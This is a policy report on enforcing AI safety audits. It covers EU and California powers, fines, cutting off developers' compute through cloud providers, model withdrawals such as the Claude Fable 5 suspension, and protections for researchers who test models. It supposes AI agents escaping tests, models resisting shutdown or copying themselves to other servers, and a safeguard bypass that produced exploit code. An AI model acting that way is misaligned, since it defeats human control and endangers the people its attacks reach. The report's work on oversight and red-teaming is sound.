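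So far the Commission has requested information from companies. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One covered the safety and security of models, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

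On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, the Commission had not announced a fine or withdrawal under these powers.

### California's proposed shutdown power

California cannot currently order an emergency shutdown of an AI model. The expert report that Governor Newsom released in November recommends giving state officials this power when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of a model. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

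CalMatters reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself. Large developers would have to show in advance that they could shut their models down. An auditor could test this better with a drill than by reading the company's emergency plan.

The report also recommends a power to limit the use of AI to design AI, which could restrict a company's internal work before it released anything. The auditing institute AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or use his existing powers to act on the recommendations, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

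### What an audit is worth in a lawsuit

Suppose a criminal uses the imaginary developer's model to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The hospital must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. If the developer had hired an auditor who approved the filter, the court would have to decide how much weight to give the approval.

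Under the May 2025 version of SB 813, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified the model at the time of the injury. This protection, which the Senate Committee on Appropriations called a "shield against liability", would have been fairly weak, because the hospital could have overcome the presumption with evidence that the court found contrary to it, and a claimant in a negligence case normally has to prove carelessness anyway. The rule would have helped developers most when the evidence of carelessness was in their own files and the victim had not yet seen it.

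The argument for a presumption is that it rewards developers who volunteer for an audit. It also gives them some certainty about what the law expects, which is valuable when courts have decided few AI cases. The bill tried to keep certifiers strict by letting the Attorney General revoke a certifier's status if a model it had certified caused significant harm.

Developers might look for the certificate that is easiest to get. Because it would bring them legal protection as well as a good reputation, they would have even more reason to choose a lenient certifier. A certificate can also be out of date by the time someone gets hurt.

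The enacted version, in GovBuddy, makes an audit relevant but not conclusive, which follows an old principle in negligence law. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a U.S. appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI auditors could likewise approve a safeguard that meets current practice but falls short of reasonable care.

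The enacted rule lets a court consider whether the auditor was independent and what it tested. It is the better rule while audit standards are immature, but it gives developers less reason to volunteer for audits. A critical audit could also help a victim prove that the company knew about a fault, so some lawyers may advise against commissioning one. This matters less in Illinois, where large developers will have to be audited anyway. If standards improve, California could reconsider a presumption for recent audits by auditors the developer did not choose.

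### Would a fine deter a large developer?

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would gain $50 million, slightly less than one day's revenue, by releasing a model on time instead of fixing the filter first. Suppose also that it has a 50% chance of getting caught and paying the maximum fine.

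| Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue | Expected cost | Deters a $50 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (Illinois, first violation) | 0.005% | $0.5 million | No |
| $3 million (Illinois, later violation) | 0.015% | $1.5 million | No |
| $600 million (EU, 3% of turnover) | 3% | $300 million | Yes |

The company earns $3 million in about 80 minutes. Even if it were certain to get caught, the Illinois fines would exceed its gain only if the Attorney General could prove 18 separate violations. The maximum EU fine would deter it if the chance of paying were above one in 12, but actual fines may be well below that because the Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted.

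Audits help by making it more likely that someone discovers a violation. If the developer in the example had a 10% chance of being caught and fined, it would take a fine of more than $500 million to deter it. If audits raised that chance to 60%, a fine of about $83 million would be enough.

But larger fines also make a lenient auditor more valuable. A developer facing a possible $600 million fine could pay an auditor many times the usual fee and still save money if the auditor overlooked the problem. States that raise their fines should also stop developers from choosing their own auditors.

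The calculation leaves out lost customers, lawsuits and embarrassment, which may worry a developer more than a $3 million fine. It also assumes that the company can pay. A company worth $100 billion cannot lose more than that, whether it causes $100 billion of harm or $1 trillion, so neither fines nor damages can fully deter it from risking the larger disaster. For risks on that scale, regulators need powers they can use before harm happens.

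## How could a developer's computing power be cut off?

A frontier AI developer cannot train or run its models without chips, so a government could stop it by ordering its compute providers to switch off those chips. Such an order would also reach models that the developer uses only internally, which an order to withdraw a product may miss. No American or EU law currently expressly authorizes cutting off a developer's compute because it failed an audit. Cloud companies can suspend customers under their own contracts, and California is considering an emergency shutdown power.

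Suppose an auditor finds in 2028 that AI agents keep escaping from the imaginary developer's tests, and the developer refuses to stop testing. The developer rents 100,000 chips from two cloud companies. It uses 60,000 to train its next model, 30,000 to serve customers and 10,000 for tests.

### Four degrees of severity

| Measure | What the provider does | Effect on the developer | Main weakness |
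|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new capacity | Turns down requests for more chips | Keeps its 100,000 chips but cannot expand | Does nothing about a present danger |
| Cap use | Limits the number of chips or hours | Has to give up some of its work | The developer chooses what to give up |
| Stop training | Ends specified training runs, and tests if necessary | The next model is late, but customers keep the current one | The provider has to tell training from other work |
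| Stop serving existing users | Shuts down the chips that answer customers' requests | Loses its income from the model | Harms customers who did nothing wrong |

In the example, the regulator needs to stop only the 10,000 test chips. Cutting off customers would do nothing about the escaping agents.

A cap on computing power slows large training runs but barely limits small ones. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 60,000 chips need about 48 days to reach the 10^26 operations at which the state laws begin to apply, and 10,000 chips need about 289 days. But those 10,000 chips could do about 3.5 × 10^23 operations in a day, which is more than enough to make an existing model stop refusing harmful requests. A developer under a general cap might also cut its safety monitoring before anything that earned money, a problem that an order naming particular workloads avoids.

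### From the finding to a stopped workload

The auditor should send its evidence to a regulator rather than issue the order itself. The regulator would then either issue an order or ask a court for one. The order should state which company and workloads it covers, when those workloads must stop, what has to keep running, and what the developer must do to regain access. It should reach both cloud companies at the same time, or the developer could move its tests from one to the other.

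Each provider then has to work out which accounts belong to the developer. Billing records help, but the developer may rent some chips through a subsidiary or a reseller. American financial sanctions also cover any company that is at least 50% owned by sanctioned parties. Applied here, that rule would cover a research firm in which the developer held 60%, but not a joint venture in which it held 40%, even if the venture ran the same agents. The order should therefore also cover anyone who runs the developer's models on its behalf.

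With a few hours' notice, the developer can save a snapshot of a partly trained model and lose little work. If AI agents are attacking someone, the computing provider may have to act without notice. It could disconnect the test machines from the internet first, which would contain the agents without destroying evidence.

The provider should freeze the developer's stored data rather than delete it. The model weights are valuable property, and the logs may contain evidence of what went wrong. The freeze should also block large transfers, because the developer could otherwise copy its weights to another provider and continue its work there.

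Essential services are harder to protect. A cloud company knows that the developer is its customer, but usually doesn't know which hospitals or emergency services use the developer's API. The developer would have to list such users in advance and agree with the provider how much capacity they need. Filters and monitoring systems also run on chips, so a hasty order could switch off the filters and leave the model running, which would be worse than doing nothing.

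Before the developer regained access, the auditor might repeat the escape tests in an isolated environment and report the result to the regulator, who would lift the order. The provider could then bring the chips back in stages. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, leaving all 60,000 training chips idle would waste about $2.9 million a day, nearly the maximum Illinois fine for a repeat violation. If the provider rented the chips to someone else, the developer would lose less money but might wait months to get them back.

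### The role of compute providers

The most detailed proposal for involving cloud companies comes from Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They want compute providers to act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, with four roles:

- As *securers*, they protect models, training data and other secrets from thieves.
- As *record keepers*, they keep basic information about who uses how much compute. This helps investigators trace an incident to a customer.
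- As *verifiers*, they check customers' identities and whether their use of compute matches what they have told the authorities.
- As *enforcers*, they limit or refuse compute to customers who break the rules.

Other industries already work this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to let some board, and banks keep records and block suspicious payments. The scheme should be easier to run for compute, because far fewer companies can supply enough for a frontier model than can offer bank accounts. It also would not affect most cloud customers, since only a few companies use that much compute.

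In the paper's account of enforcement, the provider identifies a violation and takes steps agreed in advance, such as reporting the customer or restricting its access. But most audit findings would have to reach the provider from the auditor through a regulator, because the provider cannot see most of what an auditor examines.

Providers have billing information and technical data about how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish a large training run from serving users, and to estimate how much compute each uses. In the example, a provider could probably notice that 60,000 chips had spent weeks training one model. Without direct access to the customer's code and data, it could not tell whether the training data included virology papers or whether staff had run a particular safety test. It also could not judge whether a filter met the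 limit in the developer's safety framework.

*Confidential computing*, which protects data even while a machine is processing it, might eventually let a customer prove such details without revealing its secrets. The paper leaves this for further research.

A developer might also disguise its work. If a provider looked only for very large jobs, the developer could try to split a training run among several accounts. Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion as an unsolved technical problem. Reinforcement learning is also hard to detect because the model generates large numbers of answers during training, which can look like serving customers. Enforcing an order to stop training therefore requires the developer's own records as well as the provider's measurements.

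A compute provider may have reasons to be too lenient or too harsh with a developer. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with compute and have invested in it, and Google also competes with it. These interests would have less influence on the decision if a regulator ordered the cutoff. The scheme also needs other countries to take part, because a developer could otherwise move its work to a provider abroad.

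### When the developer owns the data centre

Some developers run their own data centres. If the imaginary developer owned the 10,000 chips it used for tests, the agents would keep running on them even if its two cloud companies cut off everything else.

Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply to companies that supply their own compute, so that a developer could not escape them by calling its use "internal". Even then, the developer's own staff would have to turn off the machines. A regulator could require regular shutdown drills and send inspectors to watch. If the company disobeyed an order, the regulator would have to go to court. Cutting the building's electricity would be faster, but it could also stop the monitoring and any essential services running there.

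Who owns the chips also affects what an auditor can check. A cloud company has its own billing records, which an auditor can compare with what the developer reports. A developer that owns its chips supplies all the figures itself, so the auditor may need to check them against electricity use or equipment purchases.

### Chip supply and controls inside chips

Governments can also restrict the sale of new chips, as the United States does through export controls. These restrictions can limit a developer's growth but cannot stop it from using the chips it already has. Heim and colleagues argue that control through cloud providers is more precise and flexible. A provider can stop one customer's work and later restore it, whereas a chip is hard to get back once it has left the factory.

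Engineers could build some control into the chips. A chip might report its approximate location, which would help officials find smuggled hardware. It might also need a digital licence to keep working at full speed. If the licence lasted 30 days, refusing to renew it could take up to 30 days to have any effect, which is too slow for an emergency. A remote stop command would work faster but be more dangerous, because anyone who stole its secret key might disable thousands of machines. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, publicly opposed built-in kill switches in August 2025.

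Even secure chip controls would take years to spread, because developers would continue to use older chips without them. The controls might help with data centres that no independent provider runs, but for rented compute an order to the cloud company is simpler.

### What the law allows today

The fastest legal way to cut off a developer's computing power is probably for its cloud provider to suspend service under their contract. Amazon Web Services' standard terms, for example, have allowed it to suspend a customer whose use creates a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability. A provider might rely on such a clause if a developer's AI agents were attacking other companies. It would have a weaker case if an auditor had merely found that the developer was late in reviewing its safety framework. Frontier developers also negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly secret. A provider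 that wrongly cut off a developer could face a very large claim for damages.

A provider could remove much of this doubt by requiring a current audit for access to large amounts of compute. The contract would have to define a serious failing and give the developer time to fix it. But a provider that did this alone might lose customers to competitors with easier terms.

American courts offer a slower route. A judge can order a developer to stop running a particular system, and the order can generally also bind anyone who knows about it and actively helps the developer break it. A cloud company that knew about the order and kept running the system for the developer could therefore be in contempt of court.

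Federal export controls mainly concern foreign countries and companies. The Commerce Department can restrict the supply of advanced chips to them, but it has generally not treated remote use of a chip as an export. In 2025 it warned cloud companies that they may need a licence if they know a customer will use the compute to train AI for certain weapons or military-intelligence purposes. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 and sent to the Senate, would let the department control foreigners' remote access to restricted technology more directly. The bill would do little about an American developer that failed an audit.

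The president's main economic emergency law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, has a similar limit. The president can use it only to deal with an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. A president might use it against a foreign developer, but a safety failing at an American company would not easily meet that requirement.

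Identity checks for cloud customers are incomplete too. In 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also called for the companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models, and the department proposed rules for both requirements in January 2024. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend record keeping to American customers whose use reached frontier levels. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own in place, and no final rule appears to have followed. The proposed rules would also have let the department restrict or ban certain foreign cloud accounts to prevent cyberattacks, but would not have let it punish a company for failing an audit.

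In the European Union, a Commission order to withdraw a model would in effect stop the service for European users, but the order would go to the developer. The AI Act does not expressly let the Commission order a cloud company to stop a training run. If the developer also makes a product built on its model, such as a chatbot, officials can use product-safety law to require internet companies to restrict access to a website or app when nothing else would remove a serious risk. This could block users without affecting the developer's internal work.

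### California's "kill switch"

Governor Newsom's September order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), asked officials to recommend changes to state law that would advance the creation of a kill switch for frontier models. The order did not create a kill switch or require companies to build one. Its preamble refers to agents that worked "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat companies' security protocols.

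According to Random Lengths News, an IVO would continually check that the proposed switch worked. The state designates IVOs, but they are not government bodies, so Mondaq's description of the switch as "government-verified" is slightly misleading.

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to have a way to fully shut down a powerful model before they started training it. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train such a model, and to be able to shut down the resources those customers used. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

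Under the November 2026 report that followed his order, developers would have to prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The plans would cover stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access to systems. Independent technical organisations would test the plans regularly, checking among other things whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

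California's shutdown power is reserved for exceptional cases, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, according to Al Bayan. A failed audit would not be enough to trigger it, but an auditor's finding could help officials show that the danger was real. After each shutdown, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News.

Officials would also need to hear about a danger in time. The report recommends that developers disclose critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and within 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent. Neither deadline helps if the company hasn't noticed the problem, as happened at OpenAI during the Hugging Face attack.

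*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a proposed power to limit recursive self-improvement, which resembles a cap on compute used for one purpose. CalMatters reports that developers would also have to disclose how much compute they used to automate AI research. A cloud company could measure a developer's total use, but it would have trouble telling whether a person or an AI agent had designed an experiment. An auditor with access to the developer's records would have to check how the compute was divided between the two.

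All of this needs new legislation, and California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. The report acknowledges that disabling models already running on independent outside servers would be difficult. California might also struggle to enforce an order against a data centre in another state, because the operator could argue that California had no authority over it.

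## How could access to a model be cut off?

Cutting off access to a model mainly affects the people who use it, whereas shutting off a developer's chips stops the developer itself. People use the phrase "cutting off access" for three different acts. In a *general withdrawal*, a developer stops offering a model worldwide or in one country. In a *customer cutoff*, a developer or cloud platform stops serving one company or person. In a *tester cutoff*, a developer closes an outside researcher's account or ends an auditor's access.

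Suppose the imaginary developer sells its model through its own API and through two cloud platforms. One customer is a software company that uses the model to run a medical-records assistant for 40 hospitals.

| Act | Who controls the switch | Who loses service | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| General withdrawal | The developer, sometimes under a regulator's order; a cloud platform can remove the model only from its own service | All the model's users in the places covered, including the 40 hospitals | The developer's internal use, its other models, and copies it does not control |
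| Customer cutoff | The developer for its own API; usually the cloud platform for customers who buy there | The software company and its 40 hospitals | Service for everyone else; the software company may be able to buy the model through another cloud |
| Tester cutoff | The developer | The researcher or auditor | Sales to every customer |

A developer may find it difficult to switch off a copy of its model that runs on a customer's own systems. In a court case about ClaudeGov, Anthropic's version of Claude for the U.S. government, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court still found that Anthropic could influence the model, because the company had trained it and could in theory send updates. But a customer that can refuse updates might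 be able to keep using its copy after the developer withdraws the model.

### Why cutting off a customer does not discipline the developer

If an auditor finds that a developer's filter is too weak, cutting off a software company that uses the model punishes the wrong party. Hospitals that rely on the company's records assistant would lose it, and the filter would remain as weak as before for everyone else. If the software company paid the developer $5 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose 0.025% of it. The developer would also have to impose the penalty on itself, because it controls the API.

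A cloud platform could apply more pressure by removing the model from its catalogue. The developer would lose all its sales on that platform, but it could still sell through its own API and the other cloud.

Some developers buy access to their rivals' models, and revoking their API access can hurt them. But this affects the products that depend on the rival's model and does not make the developer's own models safer. Revocation is better suited to stopping a customer who misuses a model. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had banned accounts that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations.

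### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The clearest case of a general withdrawal began on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Three days earlier, the company had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of cybersecurity partners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued the directive, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

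CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic decided to disable both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available, and the order did not prevent its American employees from using the two disabled models internally.

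The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later learned that the reason involved a method Amazon researchers had found for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

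Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor problem. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and all eight produced the same demonstration. The company had an interest in showing that the order was a mistake, but other researchers could repeat this test. It also reports that the government's testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the suspension.

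Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. It returned later to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so the suspension had also reached copies on other companies' platforms.

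Anthropic has since proposed criteria for judging how serious such a bypass is, and is developing them with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The criteria are how much the bypass adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same work. The criteria could help officials decide when to act, but officials would need to check the scores themselves because developers have a reason to rate faults in their own models as minor.

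### Italy's order against ChatGPT

An earlier case also began with a narrower order. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, told people too little about this, and did not check the ages of ChatGPT's users. The authority also cited a data breach ten days earlier.

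OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. People elsewhere could still use it, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, remained available to Italians. In April the authority published a list of changes that OpenAI had to make. The company restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

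Both companies cut off more people or services than officials had asked them to restrict. Before issuing an order, a regulator should ask which users, models or services the developer can cut off separately. Anthropic could cut off a single model, but it could not tell American users from French ones. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Such controls would allow a narrower suspension next time but would require users to provide more personal information.

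Restricting a model before its release causes less disruption because nobody depends on it yet. The U.S. government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Fable 5 had already been released, and its users lost access after only three days. The European Commission's newer power to order a withdrawal is more direct than export controls or privacy law because it applies to the model itself.

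### When a developer cuts off a customer

In the best-known customer disputes, developers had commercial reasons for restricting access, sometimes alongside safety reasons. None of these disputes resulted from an audit.

Windsurf, a start-up that makes an AI coding tool, announced in early June 2025 that Anthropic was cutting nearly all its direct access to Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf at the time, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to keep it for lasting partners.

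Both of those reasons are commercial. Windsurf's users could still use Claude in the tool with API keys they had bought themselves, so the cutoff made Claude less convenient but did not remove it. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, and Windsurf regained direct access to Claude after Cognition, another AI company, bought Windsurf.

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic announced a rule on Chinese-owned companies, for both security and commercial reasons. It already refused to serve customers in China, but some had kept access through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the ban to organisations controlled by companies from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation that such companies own more than 50% of, directly or indirectly. The announcement mentions no transition period.

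Anthropic argued on security grounds that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. But it also warned that these customers could use Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called *distillation*, and then compete with American companies. The Decoder reports that the rule also covers customers who reach Claude through cloud providers, and that it was costly for Anthropic, possibly by hundreds of millions of dollars. That loss makes it harder to dismiss the security argument as an excuse, though a company may also accept a short-term loss to slow down a future rival.

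Anthropic applies similar restrictions to other countries. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reports that from 12 November 2026 the company would block organisations under Russian control, including on cloud platforms. An ownership test like this applies whether or not a customer has misused the model, so a Chinese-owned hospital would lose access even if it used Claude only to summarise patients' notes.

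### The Cursor cutoff that did not happen

OpenAI gave much longer notice when it decided to stop supplying Cursor, another AI coding tool. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX it would end the contract on 12 November, giving 76 days' notice. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) describes this as the longest notice the contract provided for. Cursor would keep its existing OpenAI models until the contract ended but receive no new ones.

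OpenAI said it cancelled because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. It also argued that it had a greater responsibility to control how customers used its forthcoming Astra model. But OpenAI and xAI are direct competitors, and the contract let OpenAI cancel because Cursor had changed owners, without having to show that Cursor itself had done anything wrong.

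The shutoff never took place. OpenAI extended access when the November deadline arrived, and on 2 December announced a new agreement that included Astra and kept its models in the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build. According to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026), developers could have used their own API keys even if the shutoff had gone ahead. The main effect seems to have been a delay in getting new models.

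OpenAI attributes its reversal to technical progress and stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs. It has not explained what the protections are, and the financial terms are secret. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports unconfirmed suggestions that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI data-centre capacity. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the new protections resolved the original concern or a better deal made OpenAI willing to accept the risk.

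A developer that cuts off a customer for safety reasons should be able to name the dangerous conduct, treat other customers who do the same thing the same way, and say what would restore access. The bans on the hacking group's accounts easily met the first condition, but the Windsurf decision did not. The Cursor decision is harder to classify because OpenAI cited earlier contract violations by related companies, which might predict misuse but are not evidence of it.

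### Why published weights cannot be recalled

Every request to a model behind an API passes through a server that somebody can switch off. An open-weight model has no central server. Even if the developer deletes the files from its website, people who have downloaded them can keep using and sharing their copies. They may also have made modified versions with different names and no safety training.

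The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. It may be able to end the licence of a company that breaks the terms. Losing a licence could matter to a bank, but it is unlikely to deter a criminal with a copy on a private server.

Officials could cut off many casual users of a very large model by ordering the large hosting companies to remove it. Most people use such a model through a host because running it takes so much hardware. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so holding the weights alone requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A well-funded group could still rent or buy the chips, and smaller models can run on a single computer.

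Governments can also restrict who uses an open-weight model. In October 2026 the United States ordered that products by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, be excluded and removed from federal procurement. The order for civilian agencies describes DeepSeek's free open-source models as a security threat, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies and their contractors have to comply, but the order does not delete copies that people already have. An audit of an open-weight model is therefore far more valuable before publication than after.

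### When a developer cuts off a tester

Many independent researchers test models through ordinary customer accounts. To find out whether a filter works, they have to try to get past it, which developers' terms of service commonly forbid. An automated system may mistake a researcher's attempts for a criminal's and close the account, or the developer may close it after reading an embarrassing result.

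A company can cut off outside researchers by disabling their accounts. Facebook did this in August 2021 to New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the platform. It argued that their data collection broke its privacy rules and cited its obligations under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. A senior official at the Commission replied publicly that the agreement did not prevent good-faith research. Facebook had a duty to protect users' data, but it was also deciding whether people who criticised it could continue their work.

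Auditors with contracts have more protection, but a developer that dislikes an auditor's report can still leave that auditor out of testing for its next model.

The power to cut off access can distort the evidence even if developers seldom use it. Suppose a research group compares the safeguards of five developers and severely criticizes two. If those two close the group's accounts, next year's comparison will cover only the three that did well, and the industry will appear to have improved. Other groups may soften their reports to avoid losing access. The Amazon researchers who found the Fable 5 bypass had leverage that university groups and most others lack, because Anthropic depends on Amazon for compute and sells its models through Amazon's cloud.

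A developer can cut off a customer for commercial reasons and still let it test the model. In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's general access to Claude because it believed OpenAI's staff had broken its terms. Anthropic said OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which it called standard practice in the industry.

### What a safe harbour would change

A *safe harbour* is a promise or law that protects people from penalties if they follow certain rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds for AI research. A legal safe harbour would stop developers from suing researchers who test models in good faith and disclose faults responsibly, and a technical one would stop them from suspending those researchers' accounts. To keep impostors out, an independent body could approve researchers in advance,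 or an independent reviewer could hear appeals after a suspension.

Researchers need both legal protection and assurance that they can keep their accounts. Since 2022 the U.S. Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. Exempting AI safety research from the law on bypassing digital locks would not have restored closed accounts either. The U.S. Copyright Office advised against such an exemption in 2024, partly because the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control of their own platforms.

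Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours to apply only to auditors who follow established best practices, and they don't want them to leave victims with no one to hold liable. The protection should cover a researcher who gets forbidden code out of a model in an isolated environment, reports the method privately and gives the developer time to fix it, but not one who carelessly lets an AI agent test hacking skills on the open internet, where it damages a hospital's network.

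Anthropic now invites security researchers to report possible Fable 5 bypasses through a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security faults to companies. The programme gives researchers a clear place to send findings, but it is weaker than a safe harbour with an outside reviewer because Anthropic runs it and can change the rules.

A safe harbour also would not entitle anyone to see unreleased models or internal logs. Auditors need contracts that grant this access, let the developer end it early only for a serious breach, and require the developer to tell the regulator why. The contract should let the auditor keep its access until it has re-tested any fault it reported, even if the developer has withdrawn the model from the public. An order to suspend a model should make the same exception for auditors. As worded, the June directive barred every foreign national from Fable 5,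 including the British government testers who had helped examine its safeguards before launch.

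## Does cutting off access change what developers do?

As of early December 2026, no frontier AI developer appears to have lost computing power because it failed an audit. The June 2026 directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models left the company's chips running. The available evidence therefore comes from cases in which someone lost web hosting, cloud services or chips for other reasons.

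A cutoff could be effective in several senses, so it helps to ask three questions:

- Does it stop the dangerous activity?
- Does the threat of it make developers behave better beforehand?
- How much does it cost people who did nothing wrong?

Switching off every chip a developer uses would stop its dangerous tests, but it would also cut off every customer. A developer that expects officials to be unwilling to do that has little reason to fear the threat.

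### Amazon and Parler

Parler was a lightly moderated social network popular with American conservatives. Amazon's cloud business, which hosted it, told the company several times that users' posts broke Amazon's rules, according to *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services* on Eric Goldman's blog. Parler did not deny this and said it was working on the problem. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Apple and Google removed Parler from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it. Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle* that a judge refused to order Amazon to resume hosting Parler, and that for a time Parler had only a bare-bones page on a Russian-owned service.

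After about five weeks offline, Parler returned on servers belonging to SkySilk, a Californian company. The site was slow, accepted no new users and did not seem to work on phones, according to NPR's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host*.

Many of Parler's users moved to other sites after the cutoff. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) used browsing data that a research company collected from paid volunteers to compare Parler's users with similar people who used other fringe sites. Among phone users, the cutoff lowered the chance of visiting Parler on a given day by 17.6 percentage points and raised the chance of visiting another fringe site by 15.9 points. Total use of fringe sites did not fall significantly. Customers of an AI developer with weak filters could similarly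 move to a competitor whose filters are just as weak, which would leave the public no safer.

Parler itself did change, returning with stricter rules and a promise to remove posts that incited violence. *Causal Insights into Parler's Content Moderation Shift* (Kumarswamy, Singhal and Nilizadeh, 2023) compared posts from before and after the break, using Twitter posts from the same periods to account for outside events. All the forms of toxic language it measured became significantly less common, although users shared more links to questionable sources. The researchers could collect later posts from only about 433,000 of the 4 million users they started with, so the study provides little evidence about people who left. Parler had also shrunk. In January 2022 it estimated that it had 700,000 to 1 million active users, compared with about 2.3 million daily users before the cutoff.

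Amazon's warnings had little effect, perhaps because Parler did not expect Amazon to act on them. Losing Amazon's service had more effect, though Apple's requirements probably contributed, because Parler had to tighten its rules to get back onto iPhones.

A cutoff would be harder for a frontier developer to survive than it was for Parler, which needed only ordinary servers that many companies rent out. A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of AI chips. Few companies can supply that many, and most of those chips are already in use.

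### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

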